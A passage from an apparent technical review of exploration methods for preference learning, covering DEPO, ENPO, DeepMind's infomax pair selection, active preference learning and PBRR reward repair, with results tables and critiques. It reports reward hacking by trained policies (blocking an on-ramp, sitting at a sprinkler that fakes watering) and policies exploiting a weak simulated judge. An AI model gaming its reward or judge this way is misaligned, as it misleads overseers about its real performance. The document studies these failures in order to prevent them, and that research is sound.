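DEPO's guarantee bounds the total shortfall in win rate, but the bound still contains a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights, so DEPO doesn't remove the problem that SE-POPO addresses. In general, the bound grows like $d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound of $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ for tasks where each round's comparisons have an average squared difference of at least $\gamma$ in every direction. They describe this bound as tighter, but it is never smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$ under their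 assumption that $\psi$ has a length of at most 1. The squared differences in all $d$ directions then sum to at most 1, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$.

DEPO had the best score on most benchmarks after three rounds with Llama-3-8B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Win rate on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.1% | 8.29 | 72.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 8.21 | 72.9% |
| SE-POPO | 40.1% | 8.38 | 73.2% |
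| DEPO | 41.6% | 8.45 | 74.1% |

The stated spread is about 0.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.35 on MT-Bench, so the MT-Bench lead is weak evidence of an improvement. Some of the baseline results also almost certainly don't come from fresh runs. For the first two rounds, all twelve average rewards listed for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO match those published by Chen and colleagues to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely for new runs with the stated spreads of 0.10 to 0.37.

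In a separate test on programming problems, the judge preferred whichever program passed more test cases. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones. The best earlier method, XPO, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%.

It is unclear whether the uncertainty term caused these gains. The full method averages over new responses from the policy, so $b_t$ can steer the policy towards uncertain ones. To save time, Zhang and colleagues computed the bonus only on past pairs, where $b_t$ is a fixed number, typically about 0.02. Adding 0.02 inside the sigmoid changes how strongly the bonus pushes the policy by at most about 2%. Unless the published formula contains a sign error, the bonus also raises the probability of the comparison policy's responses, whereas XPO and SE-POPO lower it.

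### Exploration when preferences are circular

All four repairs assume that a reward explains the judge's choices. With circular preferences, the learner instead searches for the equilibrium of a game between two policies. If judges always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and there is no penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

Exploration in such a game has to find responses that beat the current policy, even if they lose to others. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that INPO, a standard method that samples from its own changing policy, can fail to find them. In a problem constructed for the paper, with β = 0.01, INPO has at least a 50% chance of staying a fixed distance from equilibrium until it has drawn about 9 billion samples.

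ENPO separates improving the policy from exploring. One term in the policy's loss raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update small. This term is nearly the opposite of XPO's bonus. A second policy, the explorer, supplies unusual responses for comparison. The learner chooses an explorer that produces responses on which the current policy and some alternative policy could still disagree strongly, relative to how much they disagree on the pairs collected so far.

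ENPO's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ with no factor exponential in $1/\beta$, but the method needs very large batches. Round $t$ uses about $t^3$ labels, so 100 rounds use about 26 million. Halving the average distance from equilibrium takes four times as many rounds, so it takes about 256 times as many labels. The regret of a variant called BENPO grows only logarithmically, also without the exponential factor, but BENPO has to solve a game exactly in every round. The game's payoffs are win rates, which never exceed 1, so the BENPO result doesn't settle Li and Yan's conjecture about large rewards.

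For language models, Nan and colleagues replaced the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute, and called the result DENPO. The table shows averages over three training runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The runs with larger steps also used a KL weight one quarter as large.

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
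| XPO | – | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO | default | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO | default | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO | eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO had no advantage over INPO. It did better because it still worked with larger steps, which left INPO worse than the starting model. A learner that merely fails to explore should stall near its starting point, so INPO's decline looks more like instability. DENPO's advantage may therefore come more from the term that keeps updates small than from the explorer.

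### Which flaws show up in experiments

The flaw that Li, Oh and Li identified for penalties other than KL has the most direct experimental support. They compared models trained with the unrepaired bonus to models trained without a bonus. With the Hellinger penalty, the bonus lowered the win rate from 72.7% to 71.5% for Mistral and from 71.1% to 68.2% for Llama. With forward KL, it lowered Mistral's from 51.1% to 47.5% but raised Llama's from 67.4% to 68.0%. These are single runs, and repeated runs of the version without a bonus varied by about one point. With the usual KL penalty, the only evidence is the algebra, because the bonus is zero and leaves the training loss unchanged.

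Two experiments give indirect evidence that weak opponents make poor comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy, and again with one response from the starting model. After three rounds, the first version had a 91.2% win rate against the starting model and the second had 89.4%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller difference with DEPO, 92.5% versus 91.7%. These results fit both the sigmoid argument and Li and Yan's second example, but neither experiment varied the range of rewards, so neither tests the exponential growth.

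VPO's trap and INPO's failure to explore have been shown only by proofs about specially constructed problems. No proof or separate test supports the DEPO paper's criticism of earlier bonuses. Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO's comparisons covered more of the feature space, scoring 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for SE-POPO and 0.73 for DPO. But they did not measure whether the earlier methods had abandoned good responses after a few unlucky labels.

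## The case for choosing the most informative comparisons

An exploration bonus changes the policy so that it produces unusual responses. A learner can instead keep the same policy and choose which of its responses the judge compares. For each prompt, the learner samples many candidates from the current policy, then has the judge compare the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty.

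In the two-action example, two draws from the reference policy include both A and B about 2% of the time, while sixteen draws include both about 15% of the time. If the learner picks an A–B pair from the sixteen whenever it can, 1,000 labels include about 149 useful comparisons instead of about 20. Generating the extra responses requires more computation but no more labels.

The boldest claim for this approach is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that it matches ordinary offline training with less than a tenth of the labels.

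### Choosing pairs by disagreement

A single reward model can't show where it lacks data. If it predicts a 50% chance that one response beats another, the two may be equally good, or the training data may contain nothing like them. Asghari and colleagues therefore use an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. Their network is an ensemble of 100 small reward networks, or heads, that share one language model and add less than 5% to its parameters.

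Each head adds the outputs of two networks, one fixed at its random starting weights and the other trained on the labels. To fit the labels, the trained network has to offset the fixed network's random output. Where there are no labels, the trained network doesn't have to do this, so the heads keep disagreeing. Random starting values gave unvisited cells spuriously high scores in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but here the randomness is useful because the heads' disagreement shows where data are missing.

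For each prompt, the learner draws 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. It sends the judge the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference across the heads:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_k\Big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where $r_k$ is the reward according to head $k$. The table shows how this rule treats four pairs when half the heads predict one reward gap and half another.

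| What the heads predict | Reward gaps | Chance that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| The first is clearly better | 3 and 3 | 95% and 95% | 0 |
| The heads disagree about which is better | 2 and −2 | 88% and 12% | 0.145 |
| The heads disagree about how much better the first is | 4 and 8 | 98.2% and 99.97% | 0.0001 |

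The heads in the last two rows differ by the same four units of reward. But in the last row the judge will almost certainly pick the first response whichever heads are right, so a label would hardly help tell them apart.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers is negative or positive. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two could show only a preference about wording, while a choice between the other two shows which answer the judge thinks is right. The reward model had not yet learned from any labels, so the variance reflected only how differently the pretrained network represented the responses. As labels accumulate, the heads' predictions for familiar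 contrasts become more similar, and the rule selects other contrasts.

### Four ways to train the same policy

The policy was a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, maths, summarisation and other common tasks, and each prompt received one label. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the judge. It scored both responses and drew a label from the Bradley-Terry model.

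Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods:

| Method | Policy that supplies the responses | Pair the judge labels | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random draws | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Two random draws | From scratch, every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current policy | Two of 16 draws, at random | After every 64 labels |
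| Information-directed | The current policy | The pair of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 labels |

Each method's score was its win rate, the simulated judge's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. Offline training did worst and information-directed training did best. Periodic and online training fell between the two, as *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, also observes. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed training matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

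The online and information-directed methods differ mainly in how they choose pairs, so the gap between their win rates is a fairly good measure of how much choosing informative pairs helps. The information-directed reward model also has a larger head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other methods.

The gap between offline and online training is a less clean measure of what fresh data add, because the online method also trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model, and uses a modified update rule. Offline training does neither. Comparing periodic training with offline training doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data at small label budgets, because the first 25,600 labels in periodic training all come from the starting policy, which makes the two methods identical at 20,000 labels. The tenfold saving therefore comes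 from the combination of fresh data, the better update rule and the choice of pairs.

### The nudge that prevents collapse

Without the modified update, the online method's win rate rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided or delayed the collapse, but both gave a lower win rate than the modified update.

For each pair, the ordinary update changes the log-probability of response $y$ in proportion to a signal, and then does the same for $y'$ with the roles reversed. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε, which they call an *affirmative nudge*:

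$$\text{signal for } y = P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of beating $y'$, the ordinary signals are +0.20 for $y$ and −0.20 for $y'$. With ε = 0.02, say, they become +0.22 and −0.18, so training pushes $y$ up slightly harder than it pushes $y'$ down.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works. It may be because the policy draws each token of a candidate from only the five most likely. If it drew from all tokens, the nudge would cancel out on average, because raising the probability of what the policy produces lowers the probability of the alternatives. With draws from the top five, the nudge instead raises the total probability of those five tokens. This would counteract any drift of probability towards text that the policy never samples and the judge never evaluates, similar to the drift that Song and colleagues found in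 DPO.

The update also contains a KL penalty, but it measures the policy's distance from a running average of its own recent weights. This limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it can eventually move from its starting point. The greedy-sampling guarantees assume a fixed reference policy, so they don't cover this algorithm.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a saving of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted the same formula to the win rates of both methods after $n$ labels:

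$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If $b_1$ is the value for the information-directed method and $b_0$ the value for offline training, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{b_1/b_0 - 1}$. A rise in the saving from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million implies that $b_1$ is about 2.2 times $b_0$. If the two were equal, the saving would stay at 10 times however many labels the learner collected.

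The prompts allow about 200,000 labels per run, so the projection extends the information-directed curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, which seems unlikely for prompts like the one about lettuce, where the starting policy may already give the best possible answer and a perfect policy could only tie. If a tenth of prompts were like this, the win rate could not exceed 95%. Close to such a ceiling, both curves are nearly flat, so a small error in either greatly changes the projected saving. The projected thousandfold saving is therefore closer to a guess than the tenfold saving, which was measured.

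### A rule that lost in an earlier test

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the most common uncertainty-based rule for choosing queries and traces its use in neural reward learning to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on language models reduced the preference data needed by a factor of two to five.

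Several of the same researchers had tested the idea two years earlier in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They kept the policy fixed and trained only the reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 candidates, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro acted as the judge. To evaluate a learned reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 new responses and compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

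They tried four ways to choose a pair:

- *Passive exploration* takes two random responses.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* picks the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference, as the 2026 method does.
- *Double Thompson sampling* picks one head of the ensemble at random and takes that head's favourite response, then repeats this until it has a different second response.

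Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that passive exploration used to reach the same level. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Learning exactly how poor they are doesn't help find the best response, whereas double Thompson sampling compares only responses that might be the best.

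Asghari and colleagues nevertheless returned to the infomax rule, but report no comparison with double Thompson sampling. Infomax may have succeeded this time because the policy was changing. A fixed policy keeps supplying poor candidates, but as a policy improves, more of its 16 candidates are good, so the most uncertain pair is more likely to matter.

The 2024 paper also shows how tracking uncertainty can help a reward model correct a mistake. For one prompt, the judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the reward model in the double Thompson run ranked the second response higher, but its uncertainty range still included the right order, and it later corrected the ranking. The reward model in the Boltzmann run, which had no measure of uncertainty, still ranked the two responses in the wrong order after 40,000 labels.

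### Which pairs are worth a label

Uncertainty about a pair's reward gap doesn't always make its label useful. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a learner that has to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. Suppose the reward gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.6 for another. The first range is five times as wide, but it is entirely positive, so the learner already knows the winner and only a label on the second pair could change its prediction.

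Many earlier methods borrow from the statistical theory of experimental design and consider only the width of these ranges. Zhao and Jun divide the width by the size of the gap. If $z$ is the difference in features between two responses and $\theta^*$ holds the true reward weights, they spread the labels over pairs, in proportions λ, so as to minimise

$$\max_{z}\; \frac{\|z\|_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|z^\top \theta^*|}$$

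The ratio divides the remaining uncertainty about a pair by the pair's true reward gap. The number of labels required grows with the square of this ratio, so halving the smallest gap can quadruple the labels needed. The true gaps are unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates them as it runs. In experiments on real and synthetic preference data, it improved on existing methods.

Infomax only partly accounts for where the range lies. If half the heads predict the value at each end of a range, the variance in predicted preference is 0.017 for the first pair and 0.010 for the second, so infomax would still select the first pair for labeling.

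Whether that is a mistake depends on what the reward model is for. Zhao and Jun want it to rank every pair correctly, including pairs far from the best response. But if the goal is to train a policy, labeling near-ties may be a poor use of the budget, because a policy that confuses two nearly equal responses loses little reward.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the opposite kind of pair can be better for training a policy. They generated candidates for each prompt with 30 language models of very different quality, used various rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model judge it. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the chosen pairs with DPO, and separately trained a reward model on the same pairs. The table shows each model's gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for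 the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| How the learner chose pairs | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good response, one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as significant. Infomax was therefore clearly worse than random choice for the policy and about equal to it for the reward model. The last two rules are designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to clearer training signals. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two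 strong answers, which gives DPO little to learn from. This weakness is partly specific to DPO, since double Thompson sampling did much better with two other training algorithms when it had plenty of data.

These results can be reconciled with the DeepMind experiment. DPO uses the same pairs to learn the reward and train the policy. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs to train the reward model, then train the policy mostly on pairs with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, so their policy also learns from large gaps. They also tried methods without a reward model but couldn't make them competitive.

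*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) chooses prompts as well as pairs. The current policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of a reward ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are split, the judge labels a pair. If the members largely agree, the ensemble supplies the label, which AERO uses to train the policy but never the ensemble, so that the ensemble doesn't learn from its own predictions.

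AERO also discards pairs for which the individual members' predicted preferences are close to even, between roughly 29% and 71%. It would keep a pair for which half the members predict 90% and half 10%, even though the average is 50%. Singhal and colleagues regard close calls as noise, while Zhao and Jun think they are the pairs that most need labels.

In tests with two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three runs each, AERO used the same number of labels as online DPO and the count-based method by Bai and colleagues but reached higher win rates. Its lead over SEA, an earlier method that also chooses pairs by disagreement within a reward ensemble, was smaller but consistent. This smaller lead suggests that choosing pairs accounts for much of the benefit and choosing prompts adds a little more.

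### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026) report a negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. The method they tested, introduced by Muldrew and colleagues in 2024, first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then picks the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies.

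This did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are informative enough for a random choice to work well.

Active selection improved stability in one case. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some runs collapsed. Active selection kept accuracy within half a point of its starting value.

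The result doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind paper, because the method Oh and colleagues tested has no ensemble and doesn't measure disagreement, and they acknowledge that other methods might behave differently. The result is harder to reconcile with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where looking for large gaps helped a great deal. The difference may come from the candidate responses. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses that vary widely in quality, while a single policy's responses are much more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

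### A simulated judge

Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to train the policy and to measure its win rate. A policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors would therefore have a higher win rate. Oh and colleagues saw this happen with their weakest judge, under which some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues used a far stronger judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so exploitation on this scale is less likely, but they report no benchmark or human evaluation that could rule it out.

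The simulation also makes uncertain pairs easier to label than they might be in practice. Its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the noise depends only on the reward gap. People may make more mistakes on unfamiliar responses, where an ensemble is also most likely to disagree. If so, the pairs the rule selects would have less reliable labels than random pairs, which would reduce the saving.

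The saving is also in labels, not computation. For every 64 labels, the online and information-directed methods generate 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 responses per label. Generating that many responses is worthwhile when the labels come from paid experts, but less so when another language model supplies them cheaply.

### Responses that never become candidates

Even the most informative pair must come from the 16 responses sampled from the current policy. If the reference policy produces B once in a million responses, the first A–B comparison takes about 62,500 prompts on average with 16 candidates, compared with 500,000 with two random draws. Choosing the pair from 16 candidates can therefore speed up this first discovery by at most a factor of eight, however good the measure of uncertainty is. In the same example, XPO's bonus made the policy try B in the second round.

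Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that human feedback will eventually pick out one ingenious idea from the millions or billions that a model generates. With 100 candidates per prompt, a one-in-a-billion idea would turn up about once in 10 million prompts.

The Gemma policy draws each token from the five most likely, so a response that needs a token outside the top five at any point has zero probability. It can become a candidate only if training on other responses happens to move that token into the top five. The selection rule can't pick a response until the policy has produced it.

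Disagreement can also miss a difference between two responses that are both among the candidates. All 100 heads use the same internal representation of a response, and training the heads does not change it. If that representation is almost identical for a correct proof and a subtly flawed one, each head will give them nearly equal scores. The variance will then be close to zero, so the judge will probably never compare them. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model, and in the language model itself, among future improvements.

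## Comparing new behaviour with the reference policy in control tasks

A policy that always heads for one corner of a grid produces only runs that end in that corner, so a judge comparing even the most informative pair learns nothing about the rest of the grid. A run from a second policy can supply the missing contrast, and most designers already have a reference policy. The KL penalty uses that policy to limit how far the trained policy can diverge from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the reference policy only as a source of comparisons and doesn't penalise the trained policy for diverging from it.

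Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward that a person has written by hand, such as the average-speed reward that led self-driving cars to block an on-ramp. A written reward may be badly wrong about only a few kinds of event. If so, learning a correction should take fewer labels than learning a whole reward from nothing. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the written one.
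2. Sample runs from this policy and from the reference policy, and have a judge compare every run of one with every run of the other.
3. Fit a correction $g$ to all the labels so far and add it to the written reward.

The correction is a neural network that outputs a number for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows.

### Why the correction mostly lowers rewards

When a label contradicts the written reward, either the losing run's reward is too high or the winning run's is too low. The choice of which to correct affects what the policy tries next. The table shows a one-step task with four actions, adapted from an example by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The reference policy always picks action 2.

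| Action | True reward | Written reward | After one label, ordinary loss | After one label, PBRR's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 (reference) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first policy picks action 1, and the judge prefers action 2, the reference policy's choice. Suppose the fitted reward for action 2 must now exceed the reward for action 1 by two units. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how to split the change between the two actions, and an even split gives action 2 the highest reward of all the actions. The new policy picks the same action as the reference policy, so every later pair compares action 2 with itself and learning stops. PBRR applies the whole change to action 1, so the next policy picks action 4, the best action.

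Writing $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ for the winning and losing runs of a pair, and $g(\tau)$ for the total discounted correction along a run, PBRR minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{written}}+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second covers $D^+$, the pairs that the written reward ranks as the judge does, and penalises corrections to either run. The third covers $D^-$, the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It penalises corrections to the winner but not to the loser, so fitting mostly lowers the loser's reward.

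This design assumes that written rewards are wrong mainly by being too high, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is true of most known examples of reward hacking. They set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so the weights shrink as such pairs accumulate, and the labels can eventually outweigh the assumption.

### The optional fallback

PBRR tries only actions that score highly under the current reward, so it can miss a good action that the written reward scores too low. Suppose action 3 in the example is really worth 10. After the first correction, the policy picks action 4, and the judge prefers it to action 2, which matches their ranking under the written reward. The corrected reward already explains the labels, so PBRR makes no further correction and the policy never tries action 3.

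For such cases, the full algorithm can fall back on optimistic exploration. It assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and chooses the policies to compare as follows:

1. List every policy that could still be the best, given the labels.
2. From that list, find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that past comparisons have measured poorly.
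3. Compare the current policy with the reference policy if both are on the list and their difference, measured in the same way, is more than $1/C_1$ of the largest. Otherwise, compare the two policies from step 2.

The designer sets $C_1$ to at least 1, or to zero to switch the fallback off. With the fallback on, regret grows like $C_1\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, which matches an earlier optimistic method up to a constant. This guarantee depends more on the fallback than on the reference policy, because step 3 stops using the reference policy once the labels rule it out as the best.

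In a check on three random problems with six states each, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. But the check required a much narrower range of plausible rewards than the theorem specifies, because too wide a range would never rule out any policy.

The main experiments set $C_1$ to zero, because the list is intractable to compute when the reward is a neural network. A second theorem covers this version, assuming that the labels are noise-free, include every possible pairing of the two policies' runs, and agree with the repaired reward. If training then produces the same policy twice in a row, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This is because the repaired reward ranks the trained policy's runs at the top and agrees with the judge about every pair, so the judge can't have preferred any of the reference policy's runs to them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy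 will stop changing or be close to the best.

### Four flawed rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the four control tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used for state-based penalties, but they used a harder layout for the tomato grid.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the policy learns to do | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
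| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a simple automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a standard model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Pays for reaching a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

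They compared it with five other methods:

- One trained on the written reward with a state-based penalty and used no labels.
- One learned a reward from scratch, using the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most. Its candidate runs included some from the reference policy.
- One, called residual reward modelling, learned a correction with the ordinary loss, using pairs of the current policy's own runs on which an ensemble disagreed.
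- The last two compared the current policy with the reference policy, as PBRR does, but also penalised departures from it. One learned a reward from scratch and the other learned a correction.

The penalised methods had an advantage, because the researchers used the true reward to choose their penalties.

Scores are on a scale where the reference policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 1. PBRR's average score over three random seeds was above 0 in every task. After two rounds of labels, it scored far higher than all five alternatives except in the traffic task, where learning from scratch did equally well. With more labels, some of the alternatives caught up, but their scores often rose and then fell.

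The researchers later ran six more seeds. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. That is a lenient standard when there are several rounds, but no alternative was significantly better than PBRR at any point after labelling began.

All the labels were simulated from the true reward of whole runs, or of thirds of runs for insulin. Two rounds took 722 labels in traffic and the tomato grid, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Ranking the runs would take less work than judging every pair separately, because 361 labels come from pairing 19 runs of each policy, and a person could rank those 38 runs much faster than judge 361 pairs. Human judges may also be less consistent than the simulated one. In the tomato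 grid, increasing the noise in the labels by 10% made no difference, but doubling it lowered PBRR's score. With the noise doubled, a pair that would have been labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

### How the other methods got stuck

The tomato grid is the clearest example of why comparisons with the reference policy help. Under residual reward modelling, the first policy heads for the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. The judge compares only runs of this kind and prefers those that water more of the three. The correction therefore raises the reward around that route, so the next policy takes it too, and tomatoes elsewhere in the grid never appear in a comparison. This is an example of passive exploration failing in a task with many steps. The reference policy waters tomatoes in a different part of the grid, so comparing it with the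 sprinkler policy exposes the flaw immediately.

Learning from scratch failed differently. After about 1,800 labels, the reward model had learned that visiting more tomatoes is better, but it rewarded every entry into a tomato's cell. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

The reference policy isn't enough without PBRR's special loss. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower in all four tasks. In the tomato grid, it overvalued whatever the reference policy did and stopped exploring, as in the four-action example. Giving PBRR's loss to the other two correction methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic task. Removing either of the loss's two extra terms reduced performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

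Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried using half of each batch for pairs in which both runs came from the current policy. This lowered early scores in the tomato grid and the pandemic task, and it lowered later scores in the insulin task. But in the pandemic task, the mixed version eventually overtook standard PBRR. By then, the reference policy was probably too weak for comparisons with it to be informative.

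### How good the reference policy has to be

PBRR did about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's performance matters less than whether it visits states and actions that the current policy doesn't. A random reference policy probably also works here because policies trained on these flawed rewards are so bad. If it did worse than the trained policy, the judge would prefer the trained policy, and the labels would agree with the written reward. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy is also weak when that policy acts at random.

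The written reward matters more. PBRR could repair rewards that were too low for good behaviour, although this took more labels. For example, it repaired a version of the tomato reward that punished the agent for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. But when the researchers replaced the tomato reward with a random neural network, PBRR never came close to the best score. They recommend learning from scratch if nobody can write an informative reward.

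New policies trained on the repaired rewards from different random seeds did nearly as well as possible in traffic, insulin dosing and the pandemic task, so the repaired rewards avoided the retraining failures that McKinney and colleagues found. Training for longer than in the repair rounds maintained or improved performance in traffic and the pandemic task, but eventually made the insulin policy worse, plausibly because longer training produces behaviour that never appeared in the repair rounds and that no judge has compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair rounds used.

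### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

Most work on preferences in control tasks starts without a written reward or a reference policy, so the agent has to find varied behaviour itself. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) begins with a phase in which the agent has no task and earns reward for visiting as wide a range of states as possible. The first comparisons therefore include more varied behaviour than an untrained robot's twitching. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) starts its standard training loop with the same exploration phase.

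RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), continues exploring after this phase. It adds a bonus for visiting states on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and gradually reduces the bonus to zero. This resembles XPO's optimism, but the bonus applies to individual states along a run. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) objects that such a bonus has no guarantee in long tasks with many states. In *UBP2* (2026), the agent plans ahead for runs that combine high predicted reward with uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and long-term value. The paper reports earlier success than its baselines in most tasks.

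Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added PEBBLE's exploration phase and RUNE's bonus to the method that learns from scratch. It still fell short of PBRR's early scores in every task except traffic, where the version with RUNE's bonus matched PBRR after one batch of labels. They suggest that seeking out uncertainty is wasteful when most states are bad. For example, many insulin doses are wrong for a patient, and learning about them reveals little about the right dose.

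### Widening the data around the current policy

Another approach is to explore only near the current policy. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second, and the labelled clips show speeds between 0.5 and 1. The next update may raise its speed to 1.2, so an error in the learned reward at that speed would distort training immediately, while an error at 5 metres per second is harmless for now.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this reasoning to the choice of comparisons. Its method, QPA, selects recent behaviour for the judge to compare and trains the policy more often on recent experience. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* similarly argues that many selection rules waste labels on old behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to repeat.

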